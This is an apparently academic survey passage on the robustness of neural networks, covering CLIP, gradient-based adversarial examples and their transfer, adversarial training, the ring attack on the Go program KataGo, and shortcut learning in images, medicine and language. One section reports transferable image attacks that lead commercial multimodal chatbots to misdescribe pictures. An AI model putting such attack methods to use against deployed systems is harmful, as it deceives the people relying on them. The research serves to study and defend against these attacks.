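Familiarity with the distortions added about 30 points of accuracy. Without it, the model still reached 57% on distortions that were almost certainly absent from its training data, where guessing gives 6%. That is a little over 60% of the improvement over guessing that direct training could provide. For the networks of 2018, the equivalent figure was about 10% on the kind of noise missing from their training. The comparison is rough, since the distortions differ and that noise was among the hardest for networks, but a difference this large probably reflects a real gain in generalisation.

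CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match web images with their captions, is unusually robust. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested several possible causes, and its results suggest that the choice of training images explains most of this robustness. The number of images, the use of captions and the training objective explained little of it.

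*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested the simplest explanation for CLIP's accuracy, that its training data contained near-copies of the test images. When training images that resembled the test sets more closely than ImageNet's own images do were removed, accuracy hardly fell. This rules out near-copies as the main cause, but a broader kind of familiarity could still explain the result, because a model can learn what sketches look like without seeing any sketch close to those in the test. Li and colleagues cite later work showing that test sets of unusual styles overlap with LAION.

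*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) controlled the training data more tightly by choosing which styles of picture, such as paintings, clip art and sketches, each model saw. A wider mix of styles improved accuracy on a style the model had never seen, though not to the level of a model that had seen similar pictures. Broader data thus seems both to make fewer inputs unfamiliar and to teach the model features that carry over to those that remain unfamiliar. None of these experiments gives a single figure for how much each effect contributes, and the answer surely depends on the shift. Familiarity could account for most of the improvement on blur and compression, which are common on the web, but it can hardly account for the 57% on LAION-C.

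## Searching for the worst input

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly to fool a particular network. The experimenters who blurred photographs or rebuilt test sets did not choose their images with that aim. Searching for an adversarial example against an ordinary image classifier takes little computation and almost always succeeds.

### Following the gradient

Training calculates how a network's error responds to each weight, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A single backward pass through the network can also give the error's response to each pixel. An attacker can then hold the weights fixed and adjust the pixels to increase the error.

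Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started most of the research on worst-case inputs to deep networks. For an image *x* and a wrong label *l*, they looked for the change *r* that minimises *c*|*r*| + loss(*x* + *r*, *l*), where *c* is a constant. The first term keeps the change small and the second pushes the network towards the wrong label. People could not see the difference between the original photographs and the changed ones.

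Goodfellow and colleagues found that a single step is often enough to cause an error. They moved every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the error, so that *x*′ = *x* + ε·sign(∇ₓ*L*), where ∇ₓ*L* is the gradient of the error with respect to the pixels. In their best-known example, a network gave "panda" a probability of 57.7% for the original image and "gibbon" 99.3% after a change too small to see. They also altered the pixels of handwritten digits by a quarter of the range from white to black, which left the digits readable. One network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

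Later attacks take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient each time. If a pixel moves past the allowed limit, the attack moves it back to the limit. For small colour images, the limit is usually 8/255 of the brightness range.

### One altered image, many networks

Phatak and Koren recommended protecting a network against internal faults by taking a majority vote among several copies, which works if the copies fail independently. If adversarial examples came from the quirks of one network's training, a vote among separately trained networks should also correct the errors they cause.

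The first experiments of Szegedy and colleagues already counted against this. They split a collection of handwritten digits in half, trained two networks of different shapes on one half, and trained a third on the other. They then altered test digits to fool the first network and enlarged the changes to a typical size of 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second network got 98% of these digits wrong. The third got 43% wrong, compared with 2.7% under random noise of the same size. Before the enlargement, the altered digits fooled the third network only 5.9% of the time, so the smallest change that fools one network often doesn't fool another.

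Goodfellow and colleagues tested voting more directly by combining twelve networks that differed in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. The combination got 91.1% of altered digits wrong when the attack took all twelve networks into account, and still got 87.9% wrong when the attack used only one. When a deep network and a much simpler linear one were both wrong about a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

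A change to an input that fools one model may also fool another, which researchers call transfer. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) traced transfer to decision boundaries that lie close together in different models, so that a change that crosses one boundary tends to cross the other. They also constructed cases in which transfer fails, so it isn't universal. Still, transfer is evidence against the idea that models make idiosyncratic errors that average out. It also means that an attacker doesn't need access to a private model, because a change worked out on a public model may fool it.

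### Useful patterns that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that separately trained networks share these errors because they all respond to real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any number *f*(*x*) computed from an image *x*, scaled to average zero. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of *y*·*f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robust if it still agrees on average after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. The shape of a dog's ears is probably robust. A faint texture might be just as useful, but an attacker can reverse its agreement with the label by changing the image slightly. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network learns both robust and non-robust features.

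To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took the training images of CIFAR-10 and altered each one slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class. They relabelled the image with that class. To a person, nearly all the new labels looked wrong, so that a picture of a dog might carry the label "cat". They then trained a fresh network on these images and tested it on normal ones with correct labels. They did the same with a simplified version of ImageNet:

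| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label set by a fixed rule for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative. Suppose the rule relabels every dog as a cat. A network that had learned the visible shapes would call normal dogs cats, and if it made the same kind of mistake for every class, it would score close to zero. The CIFAR-10 network instead got 43.7% right, where guessing gives 10%. It must have learned patterns from the tiny alterations that also hold for normal photographs.

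The same idea explains transfer, since networks that learn the same faint patterns will react to the same alterations. Ilyas and colleagues tested five network designs. Those that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by images altered to fool the original network.

In another experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an attack-resistant network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with some resistance to attack. This suggests that the vulnerability comes partly from the data, not only from ordinary training.

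Critics have found adversarial examples that do not exploit predictive features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and separates them from the ones that exploit predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues accept that both kinds exist. Salvatore and colleagues object that networks resistant to adversarial examples do more than ignore particular features, because the whole set of images they assign to a class has fewer dimensions than in less resistant networks.

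Others look for a defect in how networks store information. In superposition, a network can represent more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that attackers exploit the interference between these directions. That would be awkward for connectionism, because superposition is a form of distributed representation, the property that was supposed to make networks degrade gracefully. The interference also resembles the crosstalk in the simple associative memory.

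In toy models, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that changing robustness changed the amount of superposition. In a real image classifier, they showed only that training for robustness changed the superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

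The two accounts are compatible, because a network could learn faint but real patterns and also store them in a way that interferes. If the problem lay only in storage, a better design might remove it without reducing accuracy, but if the patterns are in the data, ordinary training favours using them because they improve accuracy. The relabelling experiment is strong evidence that patterns in the data cause at least part of the problem.

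### Defences

The defence that has lasted is adversarial training, which means attacking the network during training and teaching it the right answers for the attacked images. Goodfellow's group used the one-step attack and cut their digit reader's error on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%, although its remaining mistakes still had an average confidence of 81.4%. In 2017 Madry and colleagues put the method in its standard form:

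min over θ of E[ max over δ of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ].

The inner part searches for the worst change δ within the limit, usually in several steps, and the outer part adjusts the weights θ to reduce the error that this change causes. The search makes training much slower. A ten-step attack multiplies the computation in each training step by about nine, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

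Many other defences looked good until somebody attacked them properly. A defence can spoil the gradient, so that the usual search gets lost, without removing the errors that the search was looking for. Another search then finds them. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, guards against this by running the same four strong attacks on every entry and recording any better attack that turns up later. These are some of its results for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, as of April 2026:

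| Network | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Defence that clusters the training data (2020) | 91.0% | 0.0% |
| Defence that restricts the hidden layers (2019) | 89.2% | 0.3% |
| Defence that keeps only the strongest activations (2020) | 79.3% | 7.4% |
| Adversarial training, Madry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Best entry, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |

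Accuracy under attack has risen from 44% to almost 74%, and the loss of accuracy on normal images has fallen from nearly eight percentage points to about one. But the best entry dates from 2024 and needed 300 million extra synthetic images. Under attack, it still misclassifies about a quarter of the images in a ten-category task that ordinary networks perform almost perfectly on normal images. With 100 categories, the best network on RobustBench gets 75.2% of normal images right and 42.7% under attack.

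### How much computation would close the gap

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) fitted curves relating computation to robustness and found that extra computation brings smaller gains in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 combinations of model and dataset, and their curves level off near 90% accuracy under attack. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their best network used. That computation would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time.

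The exact figure is unreliable because it comes from extrapolating far beyond the experiments. But it seems safe to conclude that larger runs of the present method will not be enough.

The ceiling of 90% arises because the attack makes some images hard for people to classify too. Three members of the research team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had got wrong, and their accuracy averaged 25 points lower than on the same images before the attack. If people could classify every image that the network got right, their overall accuracy would be about 90%, close to the level at which the curves flatten. The team judged that 727 of the attacked images no longer clearly showed the original object. For about two fifths of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, and the image often did seem to show the wrong object.

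Some of what the benchmark counts as brittleness is therefore a reasonable response to a changed image. Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's score to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%, so a gap of 17 percentage points remains. The estimate for people is rough, and it may be too high because the attack targeted the network and nobody searched for the changes that would fool a person most.

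### Small changes and people

Elsayed and colleagues showed in 2018 that images altered to fool ordinary networks can also mislead people who see them only briefly. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues reported in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that such changes bias people's choices in the direction the attacker intended. A shift in how often people pick one of two answers is far smaller than a network's confident switch from panda to gibbon. Still, it fits the view that some of the patterns networks use are really in the images, and that people's vision picks them up weakly.

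Image changes made to fool a more robust network affect people more than those made to fool a less robust one. Bartoldson and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Gaziv and colleagues in which small changes of this kind misled people about detailed photographs. They add that extra viewing time may not help. As networks become more robust, the changes that fool them look more like changes to the object itself. People and networks thus seem to differ only in how easily small changes fool them, although for ordinary networks the difference is enormous.

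### Current models that read images

Most chatbots that accept pictures pass them through a vision network, often a version of CLIP, before the language model processes them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes images that were altered to fool a set of public CLIP models and also misled commercial systems. The alterations survived ordinary degradation, such as a screenshot. In one case, given a picture of a woman beside an altered copy, Claude Opus 4.6 answered emphatically that they showed two different people, one of them a man.

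Newer models have the same weakness. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested three models of the GPT-5.6 family, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash on 1,000 pairs of images. The attack alters the first image of a pair so that a model will describe it as if it were the second. It succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, without access to the models' weights. The strongest earlier attack succeeded about 45% of the time on the same models, so testing with that attack alone would have overestimated their robustness. A score under attack is an upper limit on robustness, because a better search could lower it.

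Adversarial training helps here too. Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that adversarially training the vision network on a very large collection of images and text mattered most. Progress will be hard to measure, however. An image classifier has a fixed list of labels and an agreed limit on how much an attacker may change the image, whereas *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against language models, points out that a general-purpose model has no single task for a defender to secure.

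### A superhuman player with a blind spot

These failures may come from limited ability, in which case they should disappear once a system is far better than people at its task. Go is a good test of this because programs have beaten the best players for years and an opponent can only make legal moves. KataGo, the strongest openly available program, also learned by playing against itself, which ought to expose weaknesses.

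Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The attacking program could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights. It was trained with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. KataGo still lost 72% of the time when it examined ten million positions per move. The attacking program is nevertheless a weak player, and amateurs beat it.

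The attacking program wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way.

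The disturbance is large in one sense, since the board position is strange. But a novice can learn to see the danger to the ring, and missing it loses the game. This brittleness doesn't depend on patterns people can't see or on the geometry of pixels.

KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, and the original attack stopped working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this repair and two others:

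- **Training on known ring positions.** The original attacker won no games against the repaired program. After further training it won 92%, with a slight variant of the same trick. Another attacker found a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.
- **Nine rounds of attack and repair.** The final program beat nearly all the attacks it had seen. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the program's computation, won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096.
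- **A different kind of network.** The team replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a transformer. It lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker.

The repairs did increase the computation an attack needed, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. But the programs failed to learn how to handle the rings in general. To people, the new rings looked much like the old ones and were no harder to handle, but each variation was partly new to the program. Similarly, the networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on one kind of noise failed on another. Tseng's group suspects that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays opponents equal to itself may never explore such positions.

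### If nobody is searching

One objection is that these failures matter only when somebody is trying to cause them. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples have "extremely low probability" and so rarely or never appear in a test set. Their noise experiment supports this, since random changes of the same size did almost no harm. The evidence from Go also supports the objection, because enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring before they did.

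The objection is largely right when the goal is to predict accidents. Someone who wants to know how often a classifier will fail on a foggy road learns more from testing it on foggy photographs than from finding that it has 0% accuracy under attack. The isoperimetric argument links errors close to an input to errors under noise, but a network can have errors close to almost every input and still fail very rarely under noise.

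The objection is weaker wherever someone gains from the failure, as with fraud or the filtering of unwanted content. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives this as one reason to study attacks, along with testing the worst case for its own sake. A low failure rate is also less reassuring when there is an attacker, because while ordinary rare errors are scattered, an attacker who has found one failure can repeat it at will on every copy of the system, and often on other systems too. Years of ordinary use did not reveal to KataGo's users a flaw that a person could later exploit in game after game.

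A search can favour a network's errors even when nobody intends to fool it. If an engineer asks a network to rate a million candidate designs and builds the one with the highest score, the procedure favours designs that the network overrates, much as an attack favours inputs that it gets wrong. The more designs the network rates, the less useful its average error rate is for predicting the error on the chosen one.

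## Tests that expose reliance on accidental cues

Researchers found KataGo's blind spot by training a program to look for one. Other weaknesses appear without a search, when a cue that a network depends on is missing or misleading. Such a cue is called a shortcut if it predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on new examples from the same source, but fails when the source changes. Ordinary tests use examples from the same source, so they don't expose shortcuts. In the paper's demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well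 on new pictures arranged the same way, but did no better than chance when position no longer matched shape.

### Cows on grass

Suppose a collection of photographs has equal numbers of cows and camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A model that uses only the background scores 95% on an ordinary test, because the test photographs come from the same collection. If someone swaps the backgrounds, the model scores 5%, below the 50% it would get by guessing. It would also be 95% confident in every answer on both tests.

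Training does little to discourage this, because the error it reduces depends only on the network's answer, not on which pixels produced it. On the usual logarithmic measure, guessing has an error of 0.69 per photograph and the background rule 0.20. Only the 5% of photographs with unusual backgrounds push the network towards using the animal's shape, and a large network may simply memorise those.

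Even an ideal learner would use the background to some extent. If an animal is half hidden, its visible shape might make a cow four times as likely as a camel. If it stands on sand, the sand makes a camel 19 times as likely as a cow. Together, these make a camel the best guess, with a probability of 19/23, or 83%. Smolensky's soft constraints combine evidence in this way, which is correct for this collection of photographs but leads to errors when the animals' usual backgrounds change.

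### The simplest cue

When several cues predict the answer, networks tend to learn the simplest. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that cue alone. They built artificial data in which each cue was enough on its own for perfect accuracy. One cue needed a boundary with a single straight piece, while the others needed several pieces because the two classes alternated in bands.

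"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" tests which cues a trained network uses by shuffling a cue's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the answer. When one cue was simpler than the rest, shuffling it reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all the others made no difference. This held even with 249 complex cues. The paper also joined handwritten digits to photographs, so that a zero always appeared above a car and a one above a truck. Four well-known image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks 95.4% of the time when trained on the photographs alone.

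In another experiment, the simple cue could give at most 95% accuracy, while the complex cues still allowed 100%. Networks still relied on the simple cue alone and got about 95% of test examples right. They scored 98% or more on the training examples, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions. Networks trained without the simple cue reached 100% on the test.

This is awkward for the connectionist claim. A network that used all 250 sufficient cues could lose any one of them and perform almost as well. These networks had that redundancy in their data but came to depend on a single cue. Combining several networks, or training them against attacks, did not make them use the complex cues.

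However, the data were artificial, and the cues differed in complexity much more sharply than shape and background may in a photograph. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers had used such data because features are hard to define in real images. The paper rigorously establishes simplicity bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer. It is less certain how extreme the bias is in large networks and natural data.

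### A tag in the corner

A horse called Hans seemed to understand spoken questions because he could read the questioner's face, and he could not answer when he couldn't see it. Researchers now use "Clever Hans" to describe a model that gets its answers from unintended cues.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that often relied on a copyright tag to recognise horses. The researchers used a method that divides a model's output score among the image's pixels to map which contributed most. For many horse pictures, the map highlighted the tag, which was in the bottom corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had such a tag, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade of use. When the researchers removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the model no longer recognised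 the horse, and when they added it to a picture of a sports car, the model classified the car as a horse.

The model in this example used Fisher vectors, the older method that also appeared in the ImageNet comparison, though people often retell the story as one about neural networks. A deep network tested on the same pictures did not use the tag. The two models had almost the same average precision for horses (80.5% and 81.6%), so the benchmark did not reveal this difference. The network did rely on a different accidental cue. The experimenters had padded each photograph to make it square by repeating the pixels at its edges, and the network used plain blue padding to identify aeroplanes. They missed this when they inspected the maps by eye, and found it only when they had a program sort the maps into groups.

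### X-rays that identify the hospital

In medicine, the accidental cue may be spread over the whole image. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A network correctly identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The metal markers that technicians place beside the patient helped, but most regions of an image were enough by themselves, so cropping out the markers would not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital system.

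AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Ranking the combined patients by hospital alone, without looking at the X-rays, gave 0.861. Much of the network's combined score therefore came from telling the hospitals apart.

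Zech and colleagues then chose training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network scored higher on the ordinary test and lower on images from elsewhere. The decline at Indiana is less certain than the improvement on the ordinary test, because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia. Still, this is some of the best evidence on shortcuts in real data, because the experimenters changed the strength of the cue and saw the gap in performance grow.

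Early systems for detecting COVID-19 had an even stronger cue. Their developers took the positive X-rays from one source and the negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on data assembled this way and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on images from new hospitals. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the small letters that mark the patient's left or right side. This raised the model's odds that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 about a million-fold, while swapping random patches of the same size had far less effect. The example shows that a small change can greatly alter the model's output, but one pair is not enough to establish how often the letters determined the answer.

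DeGrave and colleagues add that X-rays from a second hospital may contain the same cue, as with the chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs. In both of their datasets, infected patients were positioned differently from uninfected ones.

### Sentences that share their words

Language models can have the same problem. In a standard task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by checking whether every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but then it would also accept "The actor was paid by the judge" as entailing "The actor paid the judge".

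In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) wrote 30,000 test pairs, and in half of them this kind of overlap gives the wrong answer. They tested four models, including BERT, a leading language model of the time. BERT scored 84% on the ordinary test. On the new pairs, the models were nearly always correct when overlap gave the right answer. When overlap gave the wrong answer, most scores were below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT scored 0% on pairs in which the subject and object swapped places.

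An ordinary test would miss this because so few examples contradict the overlap rule. Of 392,702 training pairs, 2,158 supported the rule and 261 contradicted it. On a test set with the same mix, a model that got every contradicting pair wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

BERT could probably tell subjects from objects, since an earlier study had found it good at a grammatical task that requires this, but it had not learned to use that ability here. When the experimenters added 30,000 pairs of the same kinds as those in their test, about 8% more training data, most of the errors disappeared. BERT then did well on some kinds of sentence they had left out of the added data but got 0% on others, including passive sentences where entailment was the right answer. Training KataGo on known ring positions had a similarly uneven effect.

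### Equal scores, different failures

The failures described so far could come from a cue that helps a model predict the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe another problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, where the data do not determine which cue a model should use. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on an ordinary test.

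Suppose that in the training photographs every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, and that the background *b* and shape *s* each take the value +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. A simple model computes *w*₁*b* + *w*₂*s* and answers "cow" if the total is positive. Because *b* and *s* are always equal in these photographs, only the sum of the weights matters. For a cow on sand, however, the total is *w*₂ − *w*₁, so weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give the right answer, while 0.6 and 0.4 give the wrong one. A test set from the same source could not distinguish these two models, however large it was. Training by gradient doesn't favor either one, because it changes both weights by the same amount at every step and so leaves the difference between them at its random starting value.

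D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in the more complicated networks used for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The models scored nearly the same on ordinary tests but behaved differently on stress tests, which use inputs designed to check a particular behaviour. This suggests that misleading cues in the data are not the only cause, because they should give otherwise identically trained models the same defect.

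This seems to conflict with Shah's experiments, in which every network learned the same simple cue. Networks probably all learn the same cue when it is much simpler than the alternatives, while chance matters more when the cues are about equally easy to learn. Underspecification is another reason to doubt that models with equal accuracy on familiar data will do equally well after the data shifts.

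A developer could retrain a model on the same data, get the same score on the ordinary test and release a system that fails in different cases. The two copies of Hinton and Shallice's reading network differed in a similar way after damage.

### Medical questions without the pictures

Newer models that read both images and text can be tested directly by removing the images. Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research did this with multiple-choice medical questions in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025). Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on those from *JAMA*.

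These results alone do not reveal a shortcut, because a description of the patient may be enough for a diagnosis. The clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks judged that most of the *JAMA* questions could be answered from the text. Gu and colleagues therefore picked 175 questions from the *New England Journal* that clinicians agreed require the image. Guessing would give 20%:

| Model | With the image | Without the image |
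|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% |

GPT-4o scored so low because it usually refused to answer. This is the closest of the five models' responses to fail-stop behaviour, although it looks like the worst result on a leaderboard. The other four gave answers in the same form with or without the picture. The prompts asked for only the chosen option, so some of this guessing may be a result of following instructions.

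The wrong options seem to have supplied part of the cue. When the experimenters replaced all four with irrelevant answers from other questions, GPT-5's score fell to 20% without the image but rose to 90.9% with it, as expected of a model that uses the image. Changing the order of the options had a smaller effect. It lowered GPT-5's score without the image by 5.7 points, or only ten questions.

In the last of these tests, the experimenters replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues interpret this as a brittle reliance on learned pairings of images and answers. That seems too strong, because a model that ignored the image and kept its old answer would have got almost none of the altered questions right. GPT-5 must have followed the new image about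 half the time. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to read. They found real but modest progress from one generation of models to the next.

Later work tries to build the check into the benchmark. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched six medical datasets for accidental cues, including hints in the wording of the options and marks drawn on the images, then assembled 1,000 questions with fewer of them. Accuracy fell to 5.2% with the text alone and to 12.3% with only the options. Guessing among five options would give 20%, so the selection may have favoured questions on which the text is misleading. They stress that these results do not mean models never use the images.

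*Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) proposes a finer measure for models that take in sound and pictures. For a question about the sound, a tester swaps the sound and the picture separately and records how much each swap changes the model's preference between two answers. The picture's share of the total change should be zero, and is one half if the model gives both equal weight. This measures what the model relies on when it has both inputs, which a score without the picture does not.

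### Whether the data are to blame

One defence of networks is that shortcuts are a fault in the data, since a learner can't be expected to ignore a cue that works. The X-ray experiment supports this, because the gap between hospitals vanished when pneumonia was equally common at both. The fact that extra sentences repaired BERT also supports it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* compared four collections of COVID-19 X-rays and found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in the one assembled by computer scientists, but not in the three curated by medical professionals.

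Even careful collection can leave accidental cues in the data. One of those three clean collections also supplied the positive images for DeGrave's second dataset, which took all its X-rays from a single region of Spain. Networks trained on that dataset still did badly on X-rays from elsewhere. The two results are compatible because the negative images may have come from a different source, and a check for sharpness and contrast cannot detect other cues. Developers can balance the data only for cues that someone has thought of, and the copyright tag went unnoticed for years.

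The data alone also do not explain why Shah's networks learned a cue that was right 95% of the time when perfect ones were available, or why models trained on identical data fail differently. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that simplicity bias can harm some groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because one group's examples are more complex for the network to learn. The data determine which cues are available, but the training method and the network's design affect which ones it learns.

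People and animals also use shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint, and students who pass exams by rote. People recognise an object faster in its usual surroundings, but they are much less affected than networks when those surroundings are missing. Paid volunteers averaged only 76% on McCoy's sentences. However, they scored 75% when overlap gave the right answer and 77% when it gave the wrong one, which suggests that they were not using the rule that misled the models. Shortcuts may well be common to all learners, but people can anticipate human ones more easily, and educators have had a long time to adapt exams and professional training to them.

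Broader training may remove many shortcuts. The network that ignored the copyright tag had first trained on ImageNet, and Lapuschkin and colleagues credit that larger, more varied collection of images. BERT, trained on a vast amount of text, did noticeably better than the other three models on two of McCoy's three kinds of overlap, though still far below chance. Variety probably matters more than quantity. Geirhos and colleagues point out that very large datasets still contain systematic biases, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that adding data does not necessarily help, but less biased data can.

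Broader training can also produce high scores for the wrong reason. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) starts from an earlier finding that further training on medical text alone can improve a model's score on image questions at least as much as training with the images. Many benchmark questions are also on the web, so models may have memorised the answers, which would not help them with new patients.

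## Changing the wording or length of a task for language models

Asking the same question in a different form can reveal memorised answers. A system that understands a question should give the same answer when the layout, names or word order change, and its performance should decline only gradually as the task grows longer. Early experiments found that language models failed dramatically when questions were reworded or tasks were lengthened. Several of these effects have since shrunk, partly because models improved and partly because the first measurements exaggerated them.

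### Colons, capitals and line breaks

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks, each with ten prompts (the text given to the model) that differed only in layout. For example, the prompts might label a text "Passage:" or "PASSAGE", or number the options with letters or Roman numerals. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layout was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5, tested on 320 layouts, had a median gap of 6.4 points and a largest gap of 56. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were still sensitive to layout.

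A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another, so no layout was simply better than the others. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the much larger LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points under one layout, changing the layout made the losing model win by at least two points 14% of the time.

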